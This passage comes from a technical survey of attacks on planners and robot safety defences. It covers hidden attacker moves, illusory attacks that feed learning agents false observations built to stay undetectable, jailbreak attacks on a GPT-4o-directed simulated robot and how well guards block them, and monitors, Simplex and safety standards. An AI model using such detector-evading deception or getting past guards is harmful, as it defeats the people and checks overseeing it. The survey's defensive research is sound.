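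Kulkarni and Fu prove that, in general, hiding actions doesn't help an attacker who must win within finitely many moves, whichever of the seemingly safe moves the defender picks. Such an attacker can win only from the states where an honest attacker could also win. Learning about more of the attacker's actions can only make fewer states look safe to the defender, so a move that is safe in the true game also looks safe to a defender who knows less. From any state where an honest attacker can't force a win, the defender has at least one truly safe move, and it still looks safe when actions are hidden. Hiding actions only adds bad moves that look just as good, and the defender may happen to avoid them every time.

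Hiding an action can help an attacker who only needs to win with probability one, as the four-state game proves, though it doesn't help in every game. When both players know everything, the attacker can win for certain from exactly the same states as with probability one. If those two sets of states differ when an action is hidden, the difference comes from the deception.

The negative result covers only hidden actions. A deceiver who could make the defender believe in a threat that doesn't exist might do better. Suppose the defender thinks the attacker has a third move leading from *s*₃ straight to the goal. Now *b*₂ looks like a mistake, so the defender chooses *b*₁, and the attacker wins in two moves without needing luck.

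### What the result assumes about the defender

The attacker in this model knows every action each side can take, which of these actions the defender is unaware of, and how the defender learns. The defender sees every move and updates its list of the attacker's actions by a fixed rule, which may add actions beyond the one just seen. In Kulkarni and Fu's example, someone who watches an opponent jump five stairs can infer that the opponent can also jump three or four.

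However, the defender learns only from moves it didn't know about. It infers nothing from the attacker's repeated returns to *s*₂, even though the attacker can't win under the defender's model of the game. A human defender who saw those returns would probably suspect that the attacker had a hidden move.

The positive result also requires the defender to randomise, giving every move that looks safe a nonzero probability each time. Many real planners instead break ties by a fixed rule. In the four-state game, such a planner would never lose if it always tried *b*₂ first but would lose at once if it always tried *b*₁ first, and it would have no information showing that the order mattered.

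In a larger test, the attacker had to capture two flags on a five-by-five grid and could secretly jump over walls and cut fences. Without deception, the attacker could already win from 6,133 of the 6,388 states. Hiding the special moves let it win from none of the other 255 under the strict standard, but from 237 of them (93%) when winning with probability one was enough. When the attacker had to take the flags in order and avoid the defender, hiding the moves added 144 of the 156 remaining states. These figures don't measure how long the attacker would have to wait, which could matter a great deal if either side's battery runs down.

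### Removing actions from a plan

An attacker can also interfere with a planner by removing actions available to it. Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Planning*, measured how few actions an attacker has to remove to make a plan impossible or less efficient. They tested two widely used planners: D* Lite, which finds paths and replans when the surroundings change, and Fast Downward, which solves problems in the classical form of facts and actions.

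The D* Lite experiments used mazes of 15 by 15 squares and let the attacker add walls while the agent was moving. An attacker who knew the agent's next step could lengthen or block the path in 66.9% of mazes with one wall and 82.7% with two. An attacker who knew only the agent's position and goal did nearly as well, though the paper reports two sets of figures: 57% or 60% with one wall, and 79% or 83% with two. The detours were short, averaging about two and a half steps for one wall and about five for two.

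Fast Downward did worse. The researchers took problems from planning competitions, including one based on ground traffic at Munich Airport, and removed actions before the planner started. The attack succeeded on 71% to 100% of problems in six of the seven domains when up to four actions were removed. In some domains, removing three actions out of more than 500 made 70% of the problems unsolvable. Removing two actions made every airport problem they tried unsolvable, and removing one did the same for every problem in a factory-scheduling domain.

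The seventh domain, which involved moving and processing data on a computer network, held up better, with a success rate that the paper gives as 42% in one place and 58% in another. Vie and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a goal splits into independent parts. If an aircraft has to deliver two packages and the attacker disrupts one delivery, the planner only has to replace that part of the plan. When the parts depend on each other, it may have to start again. On the network problems, removing six actions lowered the average plan cost. Fast Downward doesn't guarantee an optimal plan, and losing some actions apparently led it to better plans.

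Finding the most damaging set of actions to remove is at least NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. This gives the planner little protection, because the attacker doesn't need the most damaging set. Vie and colleagues found damaging removals in small problems by trying every action in the plan, then looked for similar patterns in large ones.

These attacks remove some of the planner's options without deceiving it. D* Lite finds the new wall and replans, and Fast Downward receives the shortened list of actions, so neither has a wrong model of what its actions do. A planner is deceived when an action is still available but its model treats the action as unavailable. Vie and colleagues mention the artist Simon Weckert, who carried 99 phones along an otherwise empty street so that mapping software reported a traffic jam and sent people around it. An error like this usually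 causes only a delay, unless the remaining routes are dangerous.

### False observations that fit the model

In the four-state game, the defender sees everything that happens. An attacker who can alter what the planner sees has more freedom, as long as the false observations look plausible. Many studies of such attacks require only that each alteration be small. Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues (2022), in *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*, argue that this is the wrong limit, because small changes can together produce a sequence of observations that could not occur.

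Researchers trained an agent to walk across a small grid to a green square while avoiding a square of lava. An attacker could lure the agent into the lava by altering a single observation, but this made the agent appear to jump sideways when it had only moved forward. An agent with a model of its own movements would notice. The researchers then penalised the attacker for showing anything the model ruled out. The attacker learned to shift the agent's apparent position consistently, so that every step looked normal until the agent was in the lava. This worked from one of two starting squares. From the other, no consistent sequence of false observations led the agent to the lava, and the attacker left it alone.

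*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a definition. Let *P* be the probability distribution over everything the agent would observe and do without an attack, and *Q* the same distribution under attack. An ε-illusory attack does the most harm it can while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*P*‖*Q*), at or below ε. This divergence measures how easily a statistical test could tell the two distributions apart. If it is zero, the distributions are identical and no test does better than guessing.

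A one-step example shows what an attacker gives up by staying hidden. The world starts in state A one third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state.

- An attacker who always shows the wrong state makes the agent wrong every time. But the agent then sees A in two thirds of runs instead of one third, and will eventually notice.
- An attacker who always shows B when the state is A, and shows A in half of the cases when it is B, leaves the frequencies exactly as they should be. The agent is still wrong two thirds of the time.

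The hidden attack reduces the agent's average reward from 1 to 1/6, while the obvious one reduces it to zero. The attacker can stay hidden here because the starting state is random, so no single observation is suspicious. In a predictable environment with an accurate model, as on the grid with the unlucky starting square, the attacker may be unable to send false observations that are consistent with the model.

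For longer tasks, the researchers built perfect illusory attacks by showing the agent a plausible starting state and then the simulated results of its actions from that state. The agent controls the simulation competently while the same commands do something else in the real system. Covert attacks on control systems likewise give the controller the readings it expects.

The main tests used four standard simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Attacks were ε-illusory, with ε adjusted to a detector that raised false alarms in about 3% of cases. The detector almost always caught older attacks but very rarely caught illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also found the older attacks suspicious, but couldn't reliably tell illusory attacks from normal runs. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart.

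Making the agent less sensitive to altered observations helped mainly against small changes. The better of two methods, which averages the agent's response over random noise, improved performance under attack by an average of 61% when the attacker could make only small changes, but by 15% when it could make large ones.

Detection still has some value, since it forces the attacker to settle for less harm. But a perfect illusory attack leaves no evidence in the observations it affects, so the agent needs information from a source the attacker can't alter, which the earlier paper calls realism feedback. In one of that paper's examples, the attacker could move two coloured landmarks in the agent's view but not the walls. The agent followed the landmarks to the wrong place, although it could have noticed that their distance from the walls had changed. Comparing the two helps only if the agent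 knows which source to trust and the attacker hasn't tampered with that source too.

The attacker in *Illusory Attacks* also has the considerable advantages of knowing how the unattacked system responds to actions and being able to study the agent's behaviour beforehand. None of the experiments involved a physical machine.

### Compromised teammates

A planner that directs several robots depends on what those robots will do as well as on its own observations. Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) study this in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, with a fleet of driverless taxis and real records of taxi demand in San Francisco. A central server assigns passengers to taxis. Some taxis are compromised and report false positions so that the server assigns them passengers, whom they never pick up.

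The server plans by rollout, which builds on a simple base policy, here one that keeps matching waiting passengers to available taxis. For each assignment it considers, the server simulates the fleet following the base policy for some time afterward, then picks the assignment with the lowest predicted cost. When the simulation matches the real system, rollout should do at least as well on average as the base policy alone.

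A compromised taxi breaks that condition because the simulation assumes it will collect its passenger, when in reality it leaves the passenger waiting. The predicted costs may then rank the assignments wrongly, and Francos and colleagues find that rollout can do worse than the base policy it was supposed to improve.

A planner that looks further ahead can lose more from a false assumption about a teammate. The simple policy uses the same false positions as rollout, but rollout also arranges the rest of the fleet around what it predicts the compromised taxi will do. Suppose one honest taxi and one compromised taxi are near the station. Rollout might send the honest one across town to meet later demand because, in the simulation, the compromised one serves the station.

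The attackers in this study must also balance influence against the risk of discovery. A taxi that claims to be far from its true position can attract more passengers, but its reports are easier to recognise as false. The monitor that Francos and colleagues propose therefore checks both whether a taxi's reported position is believable and whether the taxi picks people up. Once the server excludes the taxis that the monitor identifies, the simulation matches the fleet again and rollout regains its advantage. Until then, the guarantee doesn't hold and the server can't detect the failure.

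### Lying to an intruder

An intruder on a computer is a planner too. To take control of the machine, the intruder might download a hostile program, unpack it, install it and log out, and each step depends on the one before. The intruder can tell whether a step has worked only from the computer's output.

Rowe (2003), in *Counterplanning Deceptions to Foil Cyber-Attack Plans*, proposed that a computer under attack should deceive the intruder to make the attack plan fail. He calls each small deception a ploy. Most ploys make a precondition of a later action false, or make it look false. For instance, the system can falsely report that it has downloaded a file, and the intruder finds out only when a later step fails. The intruder then has to work out what went wrong and redo part of the plan.

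Rowe considers six ways to present a ploy:

- refuse openly, and say that it is for security;
- do it silently, for example by deleting the file while the intruder is busy with something else;
- give a false excuse;
- give an excuse that is true but misleading;
- claim that the step worked when it didn't;
- make a show of one obstacle to distract from another.

He settles on silence and false claims of success, because an intruder who gets a refusal or an excuse knows immediately that something has gone wrong. A show of resistance may work, since people who think they have outwitted a system are less likely to suspect it, but the show is hard to automate.

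His program, MECOUNTER, chooses which ploys to use and when. He tested it on a model of a break-in with 93 possible actions and up to 48 steps. In 500 simulated runs, the attack passed through 10,276 distinct states. Trying 60 ploys in each state would give 616,560 combinations, but the program found that only about 3% would make sense and hurt the attacker. It recommended 22, including faking general network problems, deleting the hostile program after the intruder logs out, and falsely reporting that files the intruder has unpacked are compressed again. On average, an intruder needed 6.6 extra steps to recover from a ploy.

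Rowe aims only to delay the intruder, noting that skilled teams hired to test a system's defences usually get in eventually. He also limits the number of ploys, because an intruder who runs into too many strange failures will suspect a trick and leave, which ends the delay. Whether the intruder's departure counts as a failure depends on where they go next.

The lies must also be consistent with each other. In *Finding Logically Consistent Resource-Deception Plans for Defense in Cyberspace*, Rowe describes software that tracks the system's earlier reports and what they imply. If the system has reported that a download failed because the network was broken, it can't let the next download succeed a second later. An illusory attack must meet the same requirement, although in Rowe's paper it is the computer that does the deceiving.

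Ordinary users can trigger false alarms, and Rowe leaves open when a system may acceptably lie to someone who may be legitimate. His simulated intruder believes every report and never plans for possible deception. He recommends using the same ploys against every attack because he expects consistency to be more convincing than surprise. An intruder who had met the ploys before, or had read the paper, would know which reports to check.

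## Which defences work, and against what?

Unlike Rowe's simulated intruder, a robot does not have to accept every report as true. It can check an action before carrying it out, compare the result with the prediction while it acts, or rely on a brake or a simpler controller to limit the damage when the planner is wrong. Which mistakes a defence can still prevent depends largely on when it acts.

### Planning for the worst case

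In classical planning each action has a single result, whereas in a Markov decision process (MDP) it can have several, each with a probability. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by its states and actions, a reward *r*(*s*,*a*,*s*′) for each step, and the probability *P*(*s*,*a*,*s*′) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The usual aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step *t* multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is below 1 so that later rewards count for less.

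People usually have to estimate the probabilities, and the best policy can change a lot when the estimates are slightly off. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, saw this as a limit on the use of MDPs for real problems. A robust MDP replaces the single *P* with a set 𝒫 of probabilities that might be true, and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

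max over π of min over *P* in 𝒫 of E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)].

Suppose the robot can carry a drink across a tiled floor or take a longer route over carpet. A drink delivered over the tiles is worth 10 points, one delivered over the carpet is worth 8 because it arrives later, and a spilled drink is worth nothing. The robot estimates that it delivers the drink 95% of the time over tiles and 98% over carpet. But the tiles may be wet, so the true success rate there could be from 70% to 98%, while the rate for carpet is between 97% and 99%.

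| Route | Expected points from the estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 9.50 | 7.00 |
| Carpet | 7.84 | 7.76 |

An ordinary planner takes the tiles, while a robust one takes the carpet. If the estimates are right, the robust planner gives up 1.66 points per trip, or about 17%. Narrowing the range of possible rates can recover this loss. Once a moisture sensor rules out a rate below 78% on the tiles, the tiles are the better choice even in the worst case.

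As long as the true probabilities lie in the set, the policy is guaranteed to do at least as well on average as its worst-case figure. This holds whatever made the floor wet, even if an adversary chose the probabilities.

Finding the policy with the best worst case is NP-hard for general sets of transition probabilities, even convex ones, according to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025). Researchers therefore usually assume rectangularity, meaning that the probabilities for each state, or for each action in each state, can vary independently of the others. Iyengar (2005) developed robust dynamic programming for such sets. Nilim and El Ghaoui's algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary dynamic programming, so robustness adds practically no computation.

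Rectangularity can make a planner too pessimistic. In an example from Grand-Clément, one action leads to a good state with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*. Suppose one of two unlabelled bottles holds juice and the other holds cleaning fluid, and the probability *p* that the juice is in the left bottle is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9. Serving from the left bottle gives juice at least 30% of the time, and serving from the right at least 10%. Tossing a coin to choose the bottle gives juice half the time whatever *p* is, so it has the best worst case. A planner that lets the two probabilities vary independently averages the two worst cases, so it rates the coin at 20% and chooses the left bottle.

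To avoid serving cleaning fluid half the time, the robot's planner also needs the option of serving nothing and a penalty for poisoning large enough to make it choose that option.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) measured, in one example, the effect of assuming that probabilities can vary independently from state to state. Under this assumption, an ordinary policy's worst-case reward was 31.5, compared with 35.6 when the set of possible probabilities kept some links between them. Robust policies raised these figures to 38.7 and 36.6. The paper cautions that the larger gain may come with lower performance under other plausible probabilities.

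Worst-case planning fails when an action's true effect lies outside the set of effects the planner considers. If the model has no state in which a guest is poisoned, no choice of probabilities can make it predict that outcome. Widening the set to cover everything that might go wrong brings back the qualification problem, because almost any action then has a terrible worst case.

### Routes between safe states

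*Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) deals with dangers from events outside the agent's control. In one example, an underwater vehicle collects samples where ships pass. After each action the vehicle takes, the environment may trigger events, such as a ship moving one square. A dead end is a state from which the vehicle can no longer reach its goal, for instance because a ship has hit it. A state is safe if no sequence of events alone can turn it into a dead end.

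The vehicle can't always stay in safe states, so the planner searches for short sequences of actions that lead from one safe state to another and work whichever events occur. As it builds a sequence, it keeps a set *D* of the facts that events might have deleted by then. It allows the next action *a* only if pre(*a*) ∩ *D* is empty, so that no event can have removed a precondition. In one problem, a ship needs eight steps to get in the vehicle's way and the vehicle needs five to cross the ship's path, so the vehicle can cross safely. If the vehicle can't safely follow its plan, it searches for a safe detour, and if there is none, it waits and searches again.

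Chrpa and colleagues tested this defence on six problems with ships and six in which an agent crosses platforms that shrink and vanish, and it succeeded in all 100 runs of each problem. A planner that ignored events and replanned only when its next action had become impossible succeeded in 49% to 98% of runs with ships, depending on the problem, and in 1% to 24% with platforms. Replanning after every event did not solve the problem, because a new plan is useless once the platform has gone. It succeeded in 47% to 93% of runs with ships and 0% to 15% with platforms.

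The perfect score depends on the generous assumptions that the agent always knows the full state, that its own actions have exactly the effects in its model, and that experts have listed the possible events and described which states are safe. So the method protects against unexpected events in the environment, but not against errors about what the agent's own actions do. It would work even against a hostile captain, as long as the ship made only the moves in the model.

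A planner that relies on fixed action sequences also gives up some tasks that a more flexible planner could finish. A flexible planner can cross three vanishing platforms in a row by stepping onto the first, waiting there until the other two are large enough, and stepping back if the first one shrinks too far. No fixed sequence works there, so a planner that needs one may wait forever, though in a safe state.

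### Guards that judge an action against the scene

A guard is a separate program that inspects a proposed action and can block it. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained for household robots. It receives a camera image and a short description of the action, and reports whether the action is risky, what kind of risk it is, and which objects cause it. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip away is fine.

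To teach the guard this difference, the team generated 15,100 pairs of images and actions. Some pairs keep the hazard and change the action, and others keep the action and remove the hazard. The team fine-tuned two small models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on 329 pairs with real photographs.

The larger model judged 54.3% of the 329 pairs correctly, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.1 and 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its score is competitive, as Choi and colleagues say, but a guard that called every action risky would have scored 54.4%, because 179 of the pairs are risky. Four people who judged a sample of the photographs averaged 85.6%.

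In a second test, the guard judged each step of simulated household tasks. The larger model wrongly flagged 38.5% of the safe steps, fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro (57.2%) but more than GPT-5.1 (29.0%) and the open model Qwen-3-VL-32B (34.0%). If the larger model's errors were independent, fewer than one in a hundred harmless ten-step tasks would finish without a false alarm.

The guard's explanation matters as well as its verdict, because it affects which remedy the planner chooses. A robot warned about slipping, for example, is unlikely to unplug a kettle that is the real hazard. When the explanation gave the right type of risk and the right hazard, planners chose a suitable remedy in 90.4% of cases, compared with 28.4% when both were wrong.

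Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the guard can't account for anything outside the camera's view, such as a lit stove behind the robot. It would presumably approve the swapped bottle, because the bottle looks like juice. They did not test the guard on a physical robot. Its input is descriptions of actions, so it can't directly check the motor commands of a vision-language-action model.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six guards on a simulated robot directed by GPT-4o. It tests them with 300 harmless orders and 300 harmful ones that are disguised or reinforced with five kinds of attack. The table gives the results for four of the guards. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to each action, Llama Guard is a general safety classifier, and RoboSafe uses a language model to reason about every small movement just before the robot makes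 it. The figures for EMBGuard and Llama Guard come from checking whole plans.

| Guard | Harm done under attack | Harmless orders blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | – | 65% |
| AgentSpec | 36% | 3% | 64% |
| Llama Guard, text only | 21% | 22% | 53% |
| Llama Guard, text and image | 34% | 12% | 58% |
| EMBGuard, text only | 20% | 31% | 46% |
| EMBGuard, text and image | 31% | 19% | 51% |
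| RoboSafe | 6% | 91% | 11% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but much of its safety came from keeping the robot idle, since it blocked nine out of ten harmless orders and made the robot more than four times slower.

The images made both EMBGuard and Llama Guard miss more harm, a poor result for a guard designed to judge an action against the scene. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture of an ordinary kitchen weakens the effect of warning signs in the text. But their attackers manipulated the wording of orders, so most of the evidence was in the text. An image may still help when the order seems harmless and the danger is in the room.

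### Monitoring during execution

Execution monitoring is nearly as old as robot planning. Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, had a program called PLANEX for carrying out its plans, which Fikes, Hart and Nilsson described in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (1972). For each point in the plan, PLANEX knew which facts had to be true for the rest of the plan to work. In the notation of the first section, with *K*ₙ₊₁ as the goal, these facts are

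*K*ᵢ = pre(*a*ᵢ) ∪ (*K*ᵢ₊₁ \ eff⁺(*a*ᵢ)).

The rest of the plan needs whatever the next action requires, plus anything later actions require that the next one doesn't supply. After each action, PLANEX looked for the latest point in the plan whose requirements were all met, and continued from there. If the drink-serving robot drops the bottle on its way, it is no longer holding the bottle as the next step requires, so the robot goes back to picking it up. If someone hands the robot the bottle, it skips that step. If no point in the plan fits, the robot needs a new plan.

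PLANEX could detect a failure only if it showed up in the facts of the model, and it treated each failure as an isolated event. Some errors are too small to detect from one occurrence but recur under particular conditions. *Regions of Inaccurate Modeling for Robot Anomaly Detection and Model Correction* (Mendoza, 2017) develops methods for finding these errors. Mendoza's program compares predicted and observed results, searches for the region of situations and actions where they differ most, and tests whether the difference is statistically significant. If it is, the program corrects the model only in that region.

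Looking at regions separately can reveal a fault that barely shows in the overall average. Suppose a robot's movements normally deviate from the prediction with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and a worn wheel shifts every left turn by 1 degree. No single turn looks odd, and over 1,000 movements, 100 of them left turns, the overall average shifts by only 0.1 degrees, or about 1.6 times its standard error. The average for left turns alone shifts by five times its standard error. Searching many regions will also turn up some that look odd by chance, so the threshold has to account for the number of regions searched.

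Mendoza tested the method on CoBots, service robots that move around an office building. The method detected that they weren't moving correctly in a particular corridor and that their wheels were beginning to fail during turns. It needs repeated observations, so it suits gradual wear much better than a one-time attack.

A robot may not need to correct its model. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) introduces CMAX, which leaves the model unchanged and steers the planner away from any action that has turned out differently than predicted. Ordinary steps cost at most 1. When an action produces an unexpected result in some state, its cost in that state rises to |S|, the number of states. That is as much as a path through every state could cost, so the planner tries everything else first.

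Vemula and colleagues prove that, if the planner can look far enough ahead, the robot reaches its goal within |S|(|𝒳| + 1) steps, where S is the set of states and 𝒳 is the set of wrongly modelled actions. With 100 states and three such actions, the limit is 400 steps, though in practice the robot usually takes far fewer.

CMAX was tested on a PR2, a research robot with two arms. The robot had to move a heavy dumbbell past a box, but its model treated the dumbbell as light. The first plan was to lift the dumbbell over the box, and the arm reached the limit of its strength partway up. The planner then raised the penalty for lifting at that height, and the robot moved the dumbbell behind the box instead. It finished in 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light object. In a test with a dead shoulder joint, the arm reached its target another way, in 13 steps instead of 10.

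Avoiding actions that the model gets wrong works less well when the model is wrong in most places. In a simulated grid where 80% of the squares were icy, CMAX needed an average of 2,869 steps, while a method that learned from experience without the model needed 996. *CMAX++* (2020) combines the two ideas by learning from experience how good a wrongly modelled action really is, so the planner can still use it if it is worthwhile.

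The proof for CMAX assumes that the robot can reach the goal from every state, and that there is always a route free of actions already known to be wrong. An irreversible error breaks the first assumption. The PR2 could try again after failing to lift a dumbbell, but a robot that serves cleaning fluid can't undo the mistake by learning from it. Someone who can make actions fail might also use the penalties to close off routes one by one, much as Vie and colleagues did by adding walls.

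Many newer robots run learned controllers that have no list of facts to check. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes two monitors for such controllers, tested in simulation and on real robots. A fast statistical test detects commands that become erratic from one moment to the next. A slower vision-language model checks the camera images for a controller that acts smoothly but makes no progress. Neither is designed to detect an action that succeeds at its task but also does harm.

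### Stopping in time

Even a perfect monitor needs time to act. An arm that moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to detect a problem and react, and then brakes at a constant rate *b* travels

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*).

If detecting and reacting take 0.15 s and the brakes slow the arm at 5 m/s², an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 7.5 cm before the brakes act and 2.5 cm afterwards, or 10 cm in all. At 1 m/s it travels 25 cm. If someone's hand is 8 cm away when the monitor detects the mismatch, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s hits it.

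Most of the 10 cm comes from the delay, so a slow check is of little use during a movement. The larger EMBGuard model takes 0.72 s per image on one graphics card. An arm that kept moving at 0.5 m/s during the check would travel about 38 cm before it stopped. If the check runs before the movement begins, the same delay only makes the arm start later.

Stopping the robot quickly is not enough to make some actions safe. Braking can't put poured liquid back in the bottle, and a guest may drink it long after the arm has stopped. Such actions need a check beforehand, or at least a pause at the last point where the robot can still prevent harm. For example, the robot might pour the drink but keep hold of the glass until someone has confirmed what is in it.

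### Limits that don't depend on the planner

A speed limit lets an engineer choose the stopping distance. With the same delay and brakes, an arm that must stop within 5 cm can move at up to 0.28 m/s. Each movement takes nearly twice as long as at 0.5 m/s, but the limit applies whatever the planner expects its action to do. Halving the speed also cuts impact energy to a quarter.

Force limits work in the same way and also have a drawback. A gripper limited to 20 N can't crush much, but in the simulations of adversarial grasps it would have dropped the altered soup can that needed 32 N. Neither limit prevents harm that takes little speed or force. A robot can still pour cleaning fluid slowly or cut with a sharp knife under light pressure.

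A limit also needs an accurate measurement of the quantity it restricts. In the earlier example, a false encoder reading makes 13 cm of movement look like 10 cm. A speed limiter that uses this encoder will allow a true speed of 0.65 m/s when the limit is 0.5 m/s, and the stopping distance will grow from 10 to 14 cm.

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), replaces the planner's commands when they become dangerous. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple one that engineers can verify stands by. A switch lets the complex controller continue only while the system will remain, until the next check, in states from which the simple controller can still keep it safe.

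In the stopping example, the simple controller brakes. The arm is in the recoverable set as long as its distance from the person is at least *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*). If the arm approaches at 0.5 m/s and is 12 cm away, the complex controller has 0.04 s left before the switch must act. The complex controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how it works.

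That argument holds only if its assumptions about the brakes and sensors are correct. If wear halves the braking deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the arm needs 12.5 cm to stop and the switch acts too late. The fallback must also be safe in the robot's actual situation. The Cruise taxi dragged the woman along the road by pulling over to reach a stable stop. A robot that froze halfway through pouring a drink would empty the bottle onto the table.

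### Checks that share an error

A second check helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose the planner and the check each miss one danger in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss one danger in 10,000. If half of the planner's misses have a cause that also makes the check miss, such as a fault in a shared camera, both miss about one in 200. That is fifty times as many, even though each is as accurate as before.

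A guard can't catch a planner's error if it makes the same error, and an adversary or a thorough search makes this worse by looking for cases that both miss. In the extreme case, the guard uses the planner's own model M, so it checks Safe(M(*s*,*a*)) a second time and gets the same answer. The round-trip check on world models adds something, but it doesn't test the model against the world either.

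A guard and a planner that are separate programs can still share errors through their training. Choi and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to write most of EMBGuard's scenarios and a Gemini model to draw the images. If those models miss a kind of hazard, a planner built on one of them would miss it too, and the guard may have learned to do the same. Choi and colleagues didn't test this.

The table sets the defences against the five places where a mismatch can enter.

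| Defence | Task description | Action model | Command and motion | Objects and surroundings | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | Only if the set covers other readings of the order | If the true effect is in the set | If the true motion is in the set | If the condition is in the set | Only if the model includes sensor errors |
| Safe-state routes | No | No | No | Events on the list | No |
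| Guard | Some harmful orders | Some missing effects | No | Visible hazards | No |
| Execution monitoring | No | Errors that show and can be undone | Yes, if there is time to stop | Changes the sensors detect | Only with an independent sensor |
| Speed and force limits | Limit impacts | Limit impacts | Limit impacts, if the limiter works separately | Limit impacts | Only with an independent sensor |
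| Simplex | Harms the simple controller can prevent | Harms the simple controller can prevent | If brakes and motors work as assumed | If the switch detects the danger | Only with an independent sensor |

Residuals and watermarking also belong in the feedback column, with the limits described earlier. Most entries in that column are "only with an independent sensor" or worse, because every defence that reacts to events needs information about them.

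Most of the defences in the table would miss the swapped bottle. The order is harmless, the arm moves gently and as commanded, the camera shows a juice bottle, and the monitor detects a full glass. Worst-case planning could help if the model had a term for the contents and allowed for poison, but a robot that always allowed for poison would never serve anything. A chemical sensor in the gripper would let the planner narrow the range of possibilities, as the moisture sensor did for the tiles.

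## What do safety standards and law require?

Safety standards and product law influence whether a maker decides that a chemical sensor in the gripper is worth its cost. Engineers divide hazards among three fields according to their cause. Functional safety covers malfunctions, such as a worn brake or a software bug. Engineers can measure how often parts fail, so they can calculate how much redundancy a robot needs. Cybersecurity covers attacks by people who look for weaknesses. Attacks have no natural failure rate, so analysts estimate how hard they would be to carry out. The safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, covers systems that work as designed but still misjudge their surroundings, as in the Cruise collision.

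Each kind of effect mismatch can fall under more than one field, depending on what caused it:

| Where the mismatch enters | Functional safety | Cybersecurity | SOTIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | An order garbled by a fault | A forged or altered order | An ambiguous order |
| Action model | A programming error | A model someone has tampered with | An effect the model leaves out |
| Command and motion | A worn joint | An altered command | A movement the arm can't make in its posture |
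| Objects and surroundings | Rarely covered | A planted object, if the analysis goes beyond software | An unusual or mislabelled object |
| Feedback | A broken sensor | Falsified readings | A working sensor that measures the wrong thing |

When a planner's search chooses an action that its model overrates, that is also a SOTIF problem, because the search is working as designed. The swapped bottle is a SOTIF problem if a cleaner filled it by mistake, but a security problem if a relative did it on purpose. If a company assigns SOTIF and security to separate teams, each team may assume the other is handling cases like this.

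### Standards for cars and factory robots

The main SOTIF standard is ISO 21448, which covers road vehicles and dates from 2022. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Testing is supposed to reveal unknown hazards, which design changes then remove or make acceptably rare. ISO 21448 does not cover malfunctions, which fall under ISO 26262, or cyberattacks.

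This is a practical way to manage the qualification problem. Engineers don't have to list every hazard, but they need evidence that the unlisted ones are rare. However, evidence from ordinary driving is of little use for a scenario that someone sets up deliberately.

ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers deliberate attacks on cars. Analysts list what an attacker could damage, describe how an attack could unfold, and rate the harm. They can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that the attack requires. The maker then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. Swapping a bottle would rate as very feasible on such a scale, since it takes no expertise and only a minute alone in the kitchen. But the standard is about a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The nearest equivalent to the swapped bottle on the road is a doctored traffic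 sign, which can deceive a car without anyone touching its electronics.

ISO revised its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO treats as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025), and Part 2 covers the robot's installation and use in a workplace (ISO, 2025). According to a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the main changes to Part 1 include clearer functional-safety requirements, a maximum-force test for robots in one of two new classes, and cybersecurity requirements "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety".

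That wording presumably covers altering a controller's calibration, which could injure a worker, but not stealing production data. It is less clear whether it covers the printed patch that disrupted real robot arms in *ExecGap*, because the attacker needs no access to the robot's software.

Part 1 also excludes household consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it doesn't apply to the drink-serving robot. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

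### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will govern most robots in the European Union from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. If a maker follows an officially recognised standard, the machine is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

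The regulation's requirement on "Protection against corruption" says makers must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Separately, control systems must withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Faults, errors in the control logic and foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations either.

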